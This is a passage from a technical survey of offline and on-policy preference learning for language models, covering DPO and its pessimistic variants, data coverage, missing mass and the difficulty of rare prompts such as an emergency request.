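| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 21 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 26 |

Raising β to about 0.42 would also give the KL penalty a limit of 11, but it would make training too cautious about responses that the data cover well. If two responses each have a reference probability of 1/2 and their rewards are 1 and 0, the KL penalty at β = 0.42 gives the better one a probability of 92%, while the mixed penalty at β = 0.1 gives it 99.97%.

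### What the chi-squared theorem requires

The theorem for χPO makes four assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- Prompts come from ρ, and both responses in each comparison come from π_ref.
- The class of policies Π contains the ideal policy for the mixed objective (realizability).
- For every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

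With probability at least 1 − δ, and β tuned to the comparator, the regret is then at most a constant times

V × e^(2R) × √[C(π†) × ln(|Π|/δ) / n],

where n is the number of comparisons. Tuning β requires knowing C(π†). Without that knowledge, a standard choice of β gives the same bound with C(π†) in place of its square root. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, because labels say little about the size of large differences. It is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

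An example from the same paper shows the difference between the penalties. There is one prompt, and the reference policy gives a mediocre response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and a common response with reward 0 makes up the rest. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the class of reward functions allows either to be the good one. With 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, so the two possible reward functions fit equally well and training may pick the wrong one. If it does, at β = 0.072 DPO puts about half of the policy's probability on the bad rare response, which halves the true reward, while χPO puts less than 1% on it.

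A larger β would protect DPO here but limit improvements elsewhere. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt and show that no choice of β makes DPO's regret against a well-covered policy shrink faster than 1/log n, whereas χPO achieves 1/√n. Halving a regret of 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons. In this example DPO returns the same policy as exact reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the result supports a conjecture by Song and colleagues that the KL penalty is too weak for a useful guarantee based on coverage of one policy.

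The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as judge. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at DPO's standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates poor settings, which is useful when a developer cannot measure true quality during training. Comparing the two at equal β somewhat favours χPO, because the same β gives it a much stronger penalty. χPO also gets worse with long training, dropping to 48.0%.

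The guarantee also depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, there may be no best response, and a common goal is to find the *minimax winner*, the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of a minimax winner is not enough to find one. They construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner with a ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any amount of data, some opponent in one of the two problems beats the learned policy in at least 53% of comparisons, on average over datasets. Checking that a policy holds up against every opponent also requires information about the opponents. An iterated version of χPO has a guarantee if, for every policy, the data cover some response strategy that does nearly as well against that policy as any strategy could.

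### Adding an imitation term

Liu and colleagues derive a pessimistic version of DPO in a different way. They start from an algorithm that rates each policy by its advantage over a baseline policy, minus a KL penalty, under the least favourable reward function. In choosing that function, the algorithm treats reward functions as less plausible the worse they fit the labels. As with FREEHAND, running the algorithm directly requires a search over reward functions for every candidate policy.

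If the order of the two searches makes no difference, the developer can instead look for the reward function whose best policy has the lowest rating. The best policy for a given reward function has the closed form π_r, and substituting it leaves a simple loss:

DPO loss + ηβ × the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from the baseline,

where η sets the strength of the pessimism. The added term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. In practice Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. In their three-response example, the imitation term moves all the probability to the response that won.

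For the algorithm with the two nested searches, they prove a regret bound that shrinks as 1/√n and depends only on coverage of the comparator. Whether this bound also holds for the simple loss is disputed. Swapping the searches requires the class of reward functions to be convex or to behave as if it were, which roughly means that a blend of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear models meet this condition, but Huang and colleagues object that neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, and prove that the guarantee can then fail.

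Huang and colleagues' counterexample is the one with two rare responses. When neither appears in the data, the two reward functions lead to policies that give every recorded response the same probability. The imitation term is then equal for both, so it cannot prevent training from choosing the wrong one. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, both rare responses would score 0.5 under it, no better than the mediocre one, and the imitation term would favour this compromise. Both theorems are correct, but only Huang and colleagues' result applies when the class lacks such compromises. It is an open question whether large networks contain enough of them in practice.

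Liu and colleagues' experiments show a modest benefit. On held-out prompts from the training distributions, GPT-4 preferred their 7-billion-parameter models to DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each figure comes from 150 examples, too few to rule out chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate adjusted for response length rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

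The guarantee also extends to a new distribution of prompts, but the bound grows by the largest factor by which any prompt becomes more common. The argument that this factor is moderate for two benchmarks rests on a plot of the training and benchmark prompts along the two main directions of a 1,536-dimensional embedding, in which they overlap. This is weak evidence, because prompts that look close together in the plot may differ in the other 1,534 dimensions.

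*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) avoids the swap by alternating between estimating the reward pessimistically and improving the policy. Huang and colleagues object that this method requires an unusual assumption about which policies the class contains and takes roughly 1/ε² rounds of training to reach a regret of ε.

### When the data policy is unknown

The ratio π/π_ref measures coverage only if π_ref produced the recorded responses. In public datasets, the responses often come from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Penalising distance from π_ref may then steer training away from responses that the data cover well and towards ones they cover poorly.

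In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) introduce PEPO, a method that instead estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models.

1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on the same scale.
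4. Rescale these minimums so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two policies give one response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another response 0.6 and 0.001. The minimums are 0.4 and 0.001, so the combined model almost always gives the response on which the policies agree. Nobody can compute the sum in step 4 for real text, but rejection sampling avoids it. The developer draws a response from one policy, accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability, and repeats until a response is accepted.

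Barla and colleagues prove a regret bound, with the KL penalty included in the value, that depends on coverage of the comparator and does not require knowing the data policy. But the proof treats each prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. There are 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the guarantee is of no practical use for text. At that length, the theorem also requires an ensemble of more than 7,500 policies, because the ensemble size must be at least 3.5 times the logarithm of the same product. The experiments used only a few. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee for general classes of policies with an unknown data policy as an open problem.

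The method nevertheless did well on UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0, taking each method at its best point in training. PEPO reached 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO, and 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with the imitation term. Plain DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then declined. The version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was not the best one, so a developer cannot rely on that loss to detect overoptimisation. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, provided the ensemble was large enough. Using too many policies made some models worse, because each policy learned from fewer comparisons.

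These figures come from a faster approximation that takes the minimum token by token. Exact rejection sampling gave better responses but took longer, and neither method produces a single set of weights that a developer could train further. Exact sampling takes longest on prompts where the policies put little probability on the same answers. Barla and colleagues suggest treating a long delay as a warning sign and having the model reply "I do not know" if no response passes within a set number of attempts. They have not tested the idea, and it would miss any prompt on which all the policies make the same mistake.

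## Collecting new comparisons during training

A developer who can collect data during training can add new comparisons as the policy changes. Sampling responses from the current policy and scoring them with an existing reward model takes only computing time. These samples show what the policy now does, but they add no information about what people prefer. Getting that information requires new labels, and each one takes an annotator's time.

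Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, draw the line at labels. They count reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model as offline learning, however many responses it samples. (HyPO, which uses new samples only to estimate the KL divergence, is also offline in this sense.)

### Rounds of new labels

By 2022, Anthropic was updating its models about once a week and having crowdworkers compare responses from the newest version. Meta did much the same for Llama 2, starting from 1.5 million existing comparisons and collecting 1.4 million more. Xiong and colleagues turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. In each round, the developer

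1. draws prompts from ρ,
2. samples one response from the policy that is best under the current reward model and the KL penalty, and another from a second policy,
3. asks an annotator which is better, and
4. refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

If the existing data cover the target policy well, the second policy can be π_ref. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a policy whose responses differ from the first policy's in the directions of feature space where the reward model is most uncertain. Pessimistic maximum likelihood uses the same measure of uncertainty to avoid these directions, but this algorithm seeks them out because an annotator will then resolve the uncertainty. With d features, only a limited number of comparisons can fall in directions where the model is still very uncertain. The number of labels needed for a regret of ε therefore grows as d²/ε² and does not depend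 on a coverage coefficient.

The theorem also requires roughly d log d rounds, or about 32,000 for 3,072 features, but Xiong and colleagues ran only three. They had no exact way to compute a neural network's uncertainty, so they used substitutes, such as taking the best of several samples as the second response.

Their main experiment is useful because it separates the effects of new responses from those of new labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests for help, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model instead of annotators to label responses. Each preference method received about 77,000 labels in total. The table shows average scores from the larger reward model.

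| Method | Labels collected during training | Score on held-out prompts | Score on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| DPO on new responses, one step | none | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| DPO on new responses, several steps | none | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO in three rounds | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The two middle methods fit a small reward model to the fixed labels, use it to choose among new responses, and run DPO on the results. The one-step version accepts only about one sample in 22,000 when β = 0.1 and a typical response scores 1 below the best one. Using 11 intermediate policies, each close to the one before, raises the acceptance rate at each step to more than a third.

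Three rounds of labelling beat DPO by 0.52 points on held-out prompts, and new responses without new labels account for 0.44 of those points. On the other dataset, they account for 0.70 of the 0.75 points. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same labels. But both sets of prompts are ordinary chatbot requests, so the last column doesn't show how the models handle rare emergencies.

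### How each round improves coverage for the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a reason why labelling the current policy's responses can be more useful than labelling the same number of old ones. It analyses on-policy DPO, in which each round samples both responses in every comparison from the latest policy, then applies DPO to the new batch.

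The policies have the form

π_θ(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(θ·φ(x, y)),

so training starts at θ = 0. The target θ* is the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, and it lies within a distance R. The coverage coefficient here compares how much features vary among responses to the same prompt. It is the smallest C such that, in every direction of feature space, this variance is at most C times as large under the target as under the sampling policy. Let C(r) be the worst coefficient for any sampling policy within a distance r of the target. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is never more than e^(2r).

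An offline learner gets n comparisons between responses from π_ref. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the learner's error in θ is at least a constant times √(C(R)/n) whatever algorithm it uses, so reaching an error of ε takes about C(R)/ε² comparisons. In the hard case there is one prompt, the target spreads its probability almost evenly over the responses, and π_ref nearly always gives the same response. Only about one comparison in C(R) involves a particular rare response, and estimating θ to within ε takes about 1/ε² of those.

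With on-policy sampling, a rough estimate from one round makes the next round's comparisons more informative. If r_k is the distance to the target after round k, then, leaving out constants,

r_{k+1}² ≈ C(r_k)/n,

where n is the number of comparisons per round. For example, take R = 5, use e^(2r) for C(r), and collect 22,000 comparisons in each round.

| Rounds completed | Distance to the target | Coverage coefficient for the next batch |
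|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 1.01 |

An offline learner with all 66,000 comparisons at once would still have an error of about 0.58. In general, on-policy DPO needs about C(R) × ln(R/ε) or R²/ε² comparisons, whichever is larger, instead of C(R)/ε². (The true constants are much larger than 1 and grow with the number of features.)

The first batch still has to contain around C(R) comparisons, because until then the learner has no evidence about which rare responses are good. Once the good responses have appeared, on-policy sampling reduces the number of comparisons needed to refine an estimate, but it doesn't make those responses appear sooner.

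A variant of the algorithm removes C(R) from the bound and needs only two rounds. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, although prompts otherwise come from ρ. The developer computes this distribution in advance to cover every feature direction, which requires a complete list of possible prompts. The theorem applies only when ε is below about 1/d. With 3,072 features and R = 5, meeting that condition requires hundreds of billions of comparisons.

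In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three on-policy rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes through its data, but it scored higher than on-policy training on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%). On the TL;DR summarisation task, a small Pythia model improved over five on-policy rounds, while offline DPO levelled off after one pass and then got worse.

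Reward models supplied all the labels in these tests. The on-policy summarisation run received five times as many labels as the offline run, which reused the first round's data. Unlike the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, these tests therefore don't separate the effect of on-policy sampling from that of more labels.

The paper also covers training on a reward model's scores directly, without turning them into noisy preference labels. The error then shrinks with the number of samples n as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but only until it reaches the reward model's own error.

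### Responses the base model rarely gives

On-policy training can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces. Best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, has the same limit. If the model gives a good response with probability p, at least one of the N is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so N has to be around 1/p or more to make a good response likely.

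Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a *coverage profile*. For a target policy π and a base model π̂, it is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N, with prompts drawn from ρ and responses from π.

Cov_N is the share of the target's behaviour that the base model under-represents by a factor of N or more. A small Cov_N is provably sufficient and, in general, necessary for best-of-N selection to match the target with a number of samples proportional to N. Researchers think reinforcement learning also needs some form of coverage, but that link is less well understood.

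Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy, the loss for predicting the next token. This equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, plus a constant. Two models can have the same KL divergence and very different profiles. Suppose each prompt has one good response, which the target always gives. One model gives it 10% of the time on 90% of prompts and one time in a million on the rest. Another gives it 3.2% of the time on every prompt. Both have a divergence of about 3.45 nats. With 100 samples per prompt, the first model finds the good response on 90% of prompts and the second on 96%. With 1,000 samples, the second model's figure rises to nearly 100%, but the first's stays at 90%.

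Chen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile was a better predictor than KL divergence of whether any of N attempts succeeded.

Coverage can also improve faster than cross-entropy as the dataset grows. If a model under-represents a recorded response by a factor of N, that record lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N compared with the true distribution. A model that does this on many records cannot be the one with the highest likelihood. This argument works however extreme the worst ratios are, whereas the KL divergence includes all of them in its average. For a class of simple language models, the divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the response, while the bound on Cov_N depends on length only through a logarithm.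 (That bound is for the exact maximum-likelihood model. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent can do worse on long responses.)

Part of this advantage comes from ignoring rare cases. If a response makes up one in a million records and the dataset has 100,000, it is probably absent, and maximum likelihood may give it a probability of 0. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only one in a million. Likewise, if a base model could never give a good response to the rare emergency request, its profile would be worse by just one in a million.

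### Faster rates for the penalised objective

Purely offline learning can also reach faster rates if the objective includes the KL penalty. Regret on this objective equals β times the KL divergence from the learned policy to the best penalised policy, an identity that Kang (2026) sets out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Close to the optimum, that divergence grows with the square of the reward error, so an error of size e produces regret of only about e²/(2β). Since e typically shrinks as 1/√n, the regret shrinks as 1/n.

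The fast rate requires a strong enough penalty. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work with S prompts, A responses and n recorded rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of their pessimistic algorithm is the smaller of

SAC/(βn) and √(SAC/n),

where C is the largest ratio between the best penalised policy and the data policy. They prove that no algorithm can do better. With 100 prompts, 10 responses, C = 10 and 100 million records, the bound at β = 0.1 is 0.001 instead of 0.01. For text, A is so large that neither bound is informative. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, find the same pattern when the penalty averages over responses from π_ref instead of the new policy.

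*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reaches the fast rate without pessimism, but its bound includes a factor of e^(1/β). For decisions with H steps, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) get a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β) in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. This factor is about 163,000 for three steps at β = 1, and adding pessimism removes it.

All these guarantees for the penalised objective still assume that the data cover the best penalised policy. This assumption holds automatically if the recorded responses come from π_ref, although C may be large. Hao and colleagues point out that if the responses come from other models, the data must include every action π_ref might take in the states that the best policy visits.

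A model can also have low penalised regret and still behave badly. Suppose π_ref gives the only good response to an emergency request one time in a million, and that this response has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. At β = 0.1, the best penalised policy gives the good response about 2% of the time. This policy has no penalised regret on the prompt, even though it fails about 98% of the time.

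Kang instead evaluates only the response that the reward model ranks highest. If the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by a fixed margin under every reward function in the class, the expected regret after n comparisons shrinks as e^(−cn). But c depends on how easily those reward functions can be distinguished using comparisons. If two of them differ only on a request that turns up once in a million draws, c is at most about one in a million. This is because n comparisons miss the request with probability e^(−n/1,000,000), which is about 90% at 100,000 comparisons.

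### Reweighting the old comparisons

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can try to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that a reward model of limited size cannot be accurate everywhere. As the policy changes, they refit the reward model to the same comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy π is likely to produce:

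w = [π(y⁺|x) × π(y⁻|x)] / [π_ref(y⁺|x) × π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The probability of the prompt cancels here too, so the method corrects for a change in responses but assumes that the prompts stay the same.

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest weight. If both responses in a pair are 1,000 times more likely under the new policy, the pair's weight is a million, and a few such pairs can dominate the fit. In the language-model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a million into 1.014 and leaves very little of the correction.

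The method still raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs, with a larger reward model as judge. However, it also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage penalises divergence from the previous stage's policy instead of π_ref. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training scored 59.6% and changing the penalty alone scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so most of the two-stage gain came from the penalty.

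*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows that K rounds optimising the same reward, each with a penalty for leaving the previous policy, give the same result as a single round with β divided by K. In its experiments, a method of this kind peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A weaker penalty probably does not fully explain the gains on TL;DR, since Ackermann and colleagues could not match their method by using smaller values of β in ordinary training.

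### The same prompts in every round

New comparisons can add missing responses to prompts that the developer already has. If the current policy drifts towards confident but wrong medical answers, for example, annotators will see those answers in the next round and can mark them down, whereas a fixed dataset might not contain any.

New rounds of comparisons help much less with the emergency request that makes up one in a million draws from the pool. Five rounds of 100,000 prompts contain 0.5 copies of it on average, and there is a 61% chance that they contain none. Collecting 500,000 prompts at once would give the same odds, because on-policy sampling changes which responses annotators see but not how often each prompt appears. Even if the request appears, the comparison may not help. If the model gives good advice 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs include a good response. The expected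 number of such pairs over the five rounds is about 0.01.

If the pool cannot produce a prompt, the expected number of comparisons for that prompt is zero in every round. Real data collection is slightly more flexible than the theory allows, because crowdworkers hold conversations with the newest model, and its earlier replies become part of later prompts. Later rounds can therefore include conversations that could not have happened before. But these conversations won't contain, say, the output of a program that neither the crowdworkers nor the model has encountered.

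Training can still change how a model responds to prompts outside the pool, because they may share features with the prompts in it. These responses can improve, as when Xiong and colleagues found higher scores on a second dataset. But if training made the response to a prompt outside the pool worse, no annotator would see that response in any round.

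## Prompts that no annotator saw

If the dataset contains no comparison for the emergency request, a learner can still get it right, but only by assuming that the request has something in common with prompts that annotators judged. Without that assumption, every learner provably fails in some case.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the emergency request has probability p and two possible responses, A and B. In the A-world, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The B-world is identical except that these two rewards are swapped.

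A learner receives n comparisons on prompts drawn independently from ρ. With probability (1 − p)^n, none of them involves the emergency request. A dataset without the request is equally likely in both worlds, because its labels depend only on rewards that the worlds share. The learner therefore treats the request the same way in both. Say it gives response A with probability q. Its expected loss on the request is then 1 − q in the A-world and q in the B-world. These add up to 1, so the average over the two worlds is one half. Datasets that do contain the request cannot make the loss negative, so in at least one of the worlds

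expected loss on the request ≥ ½ × (1 − p)^n.

This holds for any learner, however much computing power it has. The following numbers are for a request with a probability of one in a million.

| Comparisons | Chance that none involves the request | Expected loss on the request in the worse world |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.5% | at least 0.45 |
| 1 million | 36.8% | at least 0.18 |
| 4.6 million | 1.0% | at least 0.005 |

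It takes about 4.6 million comparisons to have a 99% chance of seeing the request once, and once is not enough. With a reward gap of 1, a label favours the better response only 73% of the time. A majority vote over 11 labels is wrong just under 5% of the time, so the developer would need about 11 million comparisons on average, and all 11 that involve the request would have to be between A and B. (The loss in the table is the loss on this one request. It adds only a millionth as much to the average regret.)

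### Missing mass

The missing mass of a dataset is the total probability of the prompts that do not appear in it. Each rare prompt adds very little to it, but there can be many of them. If 1% of traffic consists of 10,000 prompts, each with a probability of one in a million, then a dataset of 100,000 comparisons misses about 9,050 of them on average, which together make up 0.9% of traffic.

The expected missing mass is the sum of ρ(x) × (1 − ρ(x))^n over all prompts. Each term is at most 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.72, and is closest to that limit when ρ(x) is about 1/n. With S prompts, the expected missing mass is therefore at most S/(en). This explains the S/N term in Rashidinejad and colleagues' regret bound for problems with many prompts. The S/N term remains even when every record shows the best response, because an expert cannot demonstrate how to answer a prompt that never came up.

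No algorithm can remove this term. In one example, each of S − 1 rare prompts has probability 1/N, one common prompt takes up the rest, and a coin toss decides which response to each rare prompt is better. About 37% of the rare prompts will be missing from N records, and any learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected regret is at least about 0.18 × (S − 1)/N. The chance of missing one fixed prompt falls exponentially as N grows, but the worst-case regret falls only as 1/N, because for every N there is a problem whose rare prompts have probability about 1/N.

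Rare informative prompts also limit models that supply their own labels. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study training in which the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model gives it. They count a failure when, after one round on n samples, the model gives its own most likely response a probability of at most one half. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which the share of prompts with failures is at least about

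√(κ₀ × ln|Π| / n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's most likely response. In the hard case, few prompts carry information. If the most likely response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, κ₀ is about 38,000, so one round on 100,000 samples guarantees very little.

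Fu and colleagues also prove that the influence of κ₀ fades exponentially over further rounds. But they count a failure when the model lacks confidence in its response, regardless of the response's quality. If the starting model is the same in the A-world and the B-world, it gives the same scores in both, and more rounds can only make it more certain of whichever response it already favoured.

### Pessimism without data

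On a prompt with no records, the lower-confidence-bound rule gives every response the same score, −1, so it picks one arbitrarily. Rashidinejad and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has no basis for finding the best response in this case. Their guarantee still holds because such prompts have little total probability.

Other kinds of pessimism break the tie differently. If a policy gives A with probability q, its worst-case value over the two worlds is the smaller of q and 1 − q. This is highest at q = ½, so a learner that maximises it gives A half the time. FREEHAND, the general algorithm for learning from comparisons, instead maximises the worst-case advantage over a baseline policy. If the baseline gives A with probability q₀, the advantage is q − q₀ in the A-world and q₀ − q in the B-world. The smaller of the two is highest when q = q₀, so the learner copies the baseline. This is reasonable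 if the original model already handles emergencies well, but the comparisons have contributed nothing to the result.

Pessimism can also fail where a simple rule would succeed. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, each response is either good or bad, and A is good on every prompt except at most one, where B is good. The learner does not know which prompt, if any, is the exception. If it gives A unless the data show that A is bad on that prompt, it will be wrong on at most one prompt. The pessimistic method scores each response by the lowest reward that any function consistent with the data gives it. Until annotators find the exception, some consistent function makes A bad on any unseen prompt, and another makes B bad. Both responses therefore score 0, and the method has no basis for choosing between them.

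The simple rule works because exceptions are rare. But if the emergency request is the exception, the rule gives the wrong response to it.

### Assumptions that connect prompts

If only exact matches count, almost every message to a chatbot is a prompt that no annotator saw. The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass, the probability that a new prompt is absent from the data, is the share of records whose prompt occurs exactly once. People rarely type the same long message twice, so this share is close to 1 in a typical set of chat prompts. Yet preference training does improve responses to new messages, so models must generalize across prompts.

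The two-world argument fails when the learner knows enough to rule out one of the worlds. Feature coverage makes this precise for a single prompt. Suppose the reward is θ₁ times the amount of detail in a response plus θ₂ times a second feature, which is 1 if the response tells the person to call an ambulance and 0 otherwise. Annotators have judged 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday questions. In every pair, one response had one unit more detail than the other, and neither mentioned an ambulance. If θ₁ is 0.5, these comparisons determine it to within about 0.013 at 95% confidence. They give no information about θ₂, but suppose we know it lies between −1 and 1.

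Now take several pairs of responses to the emergency request, which is not in the data.

| Difference in features (detail, ambulance) | Difference in reward | Is the better response known? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.40, give or take 0.01 | yes |
| (0, 1) | anywhere from −1 to 1 | no |
| (0.8, 0.1) | about 0.3 to 0.5 | yes |
| (0.8, 1) | about −0.6 to 1.4 | no |

The third row assumes a weak hint about the ambulance, which counts as 0.1. The coverage measure from pessimistic maximum likelihood leads to the same conclusion. With λ = 0.0001, it is about 0.8 for the difference (0.8, 0) and 100 for (0, 1).

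This guarantee is much stronger than one that holds only on average over prompts. Whenever the confidence ellipsoid contains the true weights, the interval for every pair of responses is correct on every prompt, however rare. A developer can compute the interval for a new prompt without collecting any labels for it.

Learning can still be possible without linear rewards, provided that Hanneke and colleagues' alignment dimension is finite. The proof that it has to be finite repeats the two-world argument many times. If the dimension is infinite, then for any d there are d pairs of responses for which the class of reward functions allows every pattern of better and worse. A coin toss decides the good response in each pair. If annotators label k responses to each of m training prompts, they see responses from at most mk pairs. When d is at least 4mk², the k candidates for a new prompt all come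 from unseen pairs at least three quarters of the time, and the learner's choice is then wrong half the time, so the expected error is at least 3/8. With 100,000 training prompts and two labelled responses to each, 1.6 million pairs are enough to give this bound.

When the dimension d is finite, the number of training prompts needed for an error rate of ε is about k²d/ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But ε is an average over prompts, so the learner can fail on the emergency request every time and still satisfy the theorem unless ε is below one in a million. If the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time, an error rate that low requires k to be about 145 candidates per prompt. Even with a dimension of only 10, the formula gives around 200 billion training prompts.

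The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that new prompts come from the training distribution. The reference policy must give a good response with at least some fixed probability on essentially every prompt, which it may not do on prompts about emergencies.

A learner may need no data at all if the problem has the right structure. In another of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, we can think of the responses as ordered from most to least cautious. Every response up to some limit is good and every response beyond it is bad, but the limit varies unpredictably between prompts. The reference policy produces only the last good response and the first bad one, equally often. A learner that uses the training data to label each response good or bad does no better than chance on a new prompt, because the limit there is unknown. But choosing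 the most cautious candidate is always right, provided at least one candidate is good. Pessimism works here because it also leads to choosing the most cautious candidate.

### Structure that the data cannot check

In the first row of the table, the more detailed response to the emergency request is estimated to be better by 0.40. But someone whose friend has stopped breathing probably needs a few short instructions. Suppose the true reward has a third feature, with a weight of −1, that equals the amount of detail on emergency prompts and 0 on all others. The more detailed response is then worse by 0.40, and the narrow interval does not contain the true difference.

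The third feature is 0 in every recorded comparison, so models with and without it fit the data equally well. The developer can't use held-out comparisons to tell them apart either, because those come from the same pool and are just as unlikely to include the emergency. If the developer knew that the two-feature model was off by at most 0.1 on any pair, widening each interval by 0.1 would restore the guarantee, but nothing in the data provides such a limit.

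Hanneke and colleagues give an extreme case in which fitting the training labels perfectly does not help on unseen prompts. Response A is good on every prompt, and response B is good on some prompts and bad on others. A reward function can match every training label and still give B the same high reward as A on all unseen prompts. If B is bad on those prompts and the learner breaks ties in favour of B, it chooses the bad response on all of them.

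Neural networks add a difficulty because they learn their features. Pretraining probably teaches a model to distinguish a real emergency from a question about first aid. If the features keep that distinction, the emergency request will have a component that the comparisons don't cover, and the measured uncertainty will be large, as it should be. But training on the comparisons does nothing to preserve a distinction that none of them uses. If the network comes to represent the emergency as an ordinary medical question, the measured uncertainty will be small.

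Testing the trained policy on more prompts doesn't solve the problem if the scores come from the learned reward model. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's measured score and its true value by the sum of three errors: the sampling error from using a limited number of prompts and responses, the reward model's error on the new distribution, and the error from capping extreme values of the KL penalty to keep training stable. More evaluation prompts reduce only the sampling error, so a developer could include the emergency request in the evaluation set and still see a high score for a harmful response.

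Tang and colleagues extend the bound to policies that the developer selects after seeing the evaluation results, but this changes only the sampling part. Every deployment prompt must still have a positive probability in the labelled pool. They also recommend that, if every response costs the same to generate, developers spend their budget on one response to each of as many prompts as possible, because extra responses to the same prompts cannot make up for a lack of prompts.

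### Labels that mislead on a few prompts

Annotators may see a rare kind of prompt and consistently prefer the wrong response to it. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, studies feedback that is biased on a share α of prompts. Two worlds have different rewards on those prompts and the same rewards everywhere else. After n prompts, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least

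(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

Here γ is the average reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong world, and ε is how far the label probabilities are from one half. If α is one in a million, n is 100,000 and the label probabilities are 73% and 27%, the bound is 0.24γ. Gaikwad also states that if an oracle marks the affected prompts, the learner can reduce its regret to η after about ln(γ/η) / (2αε²) prompts.

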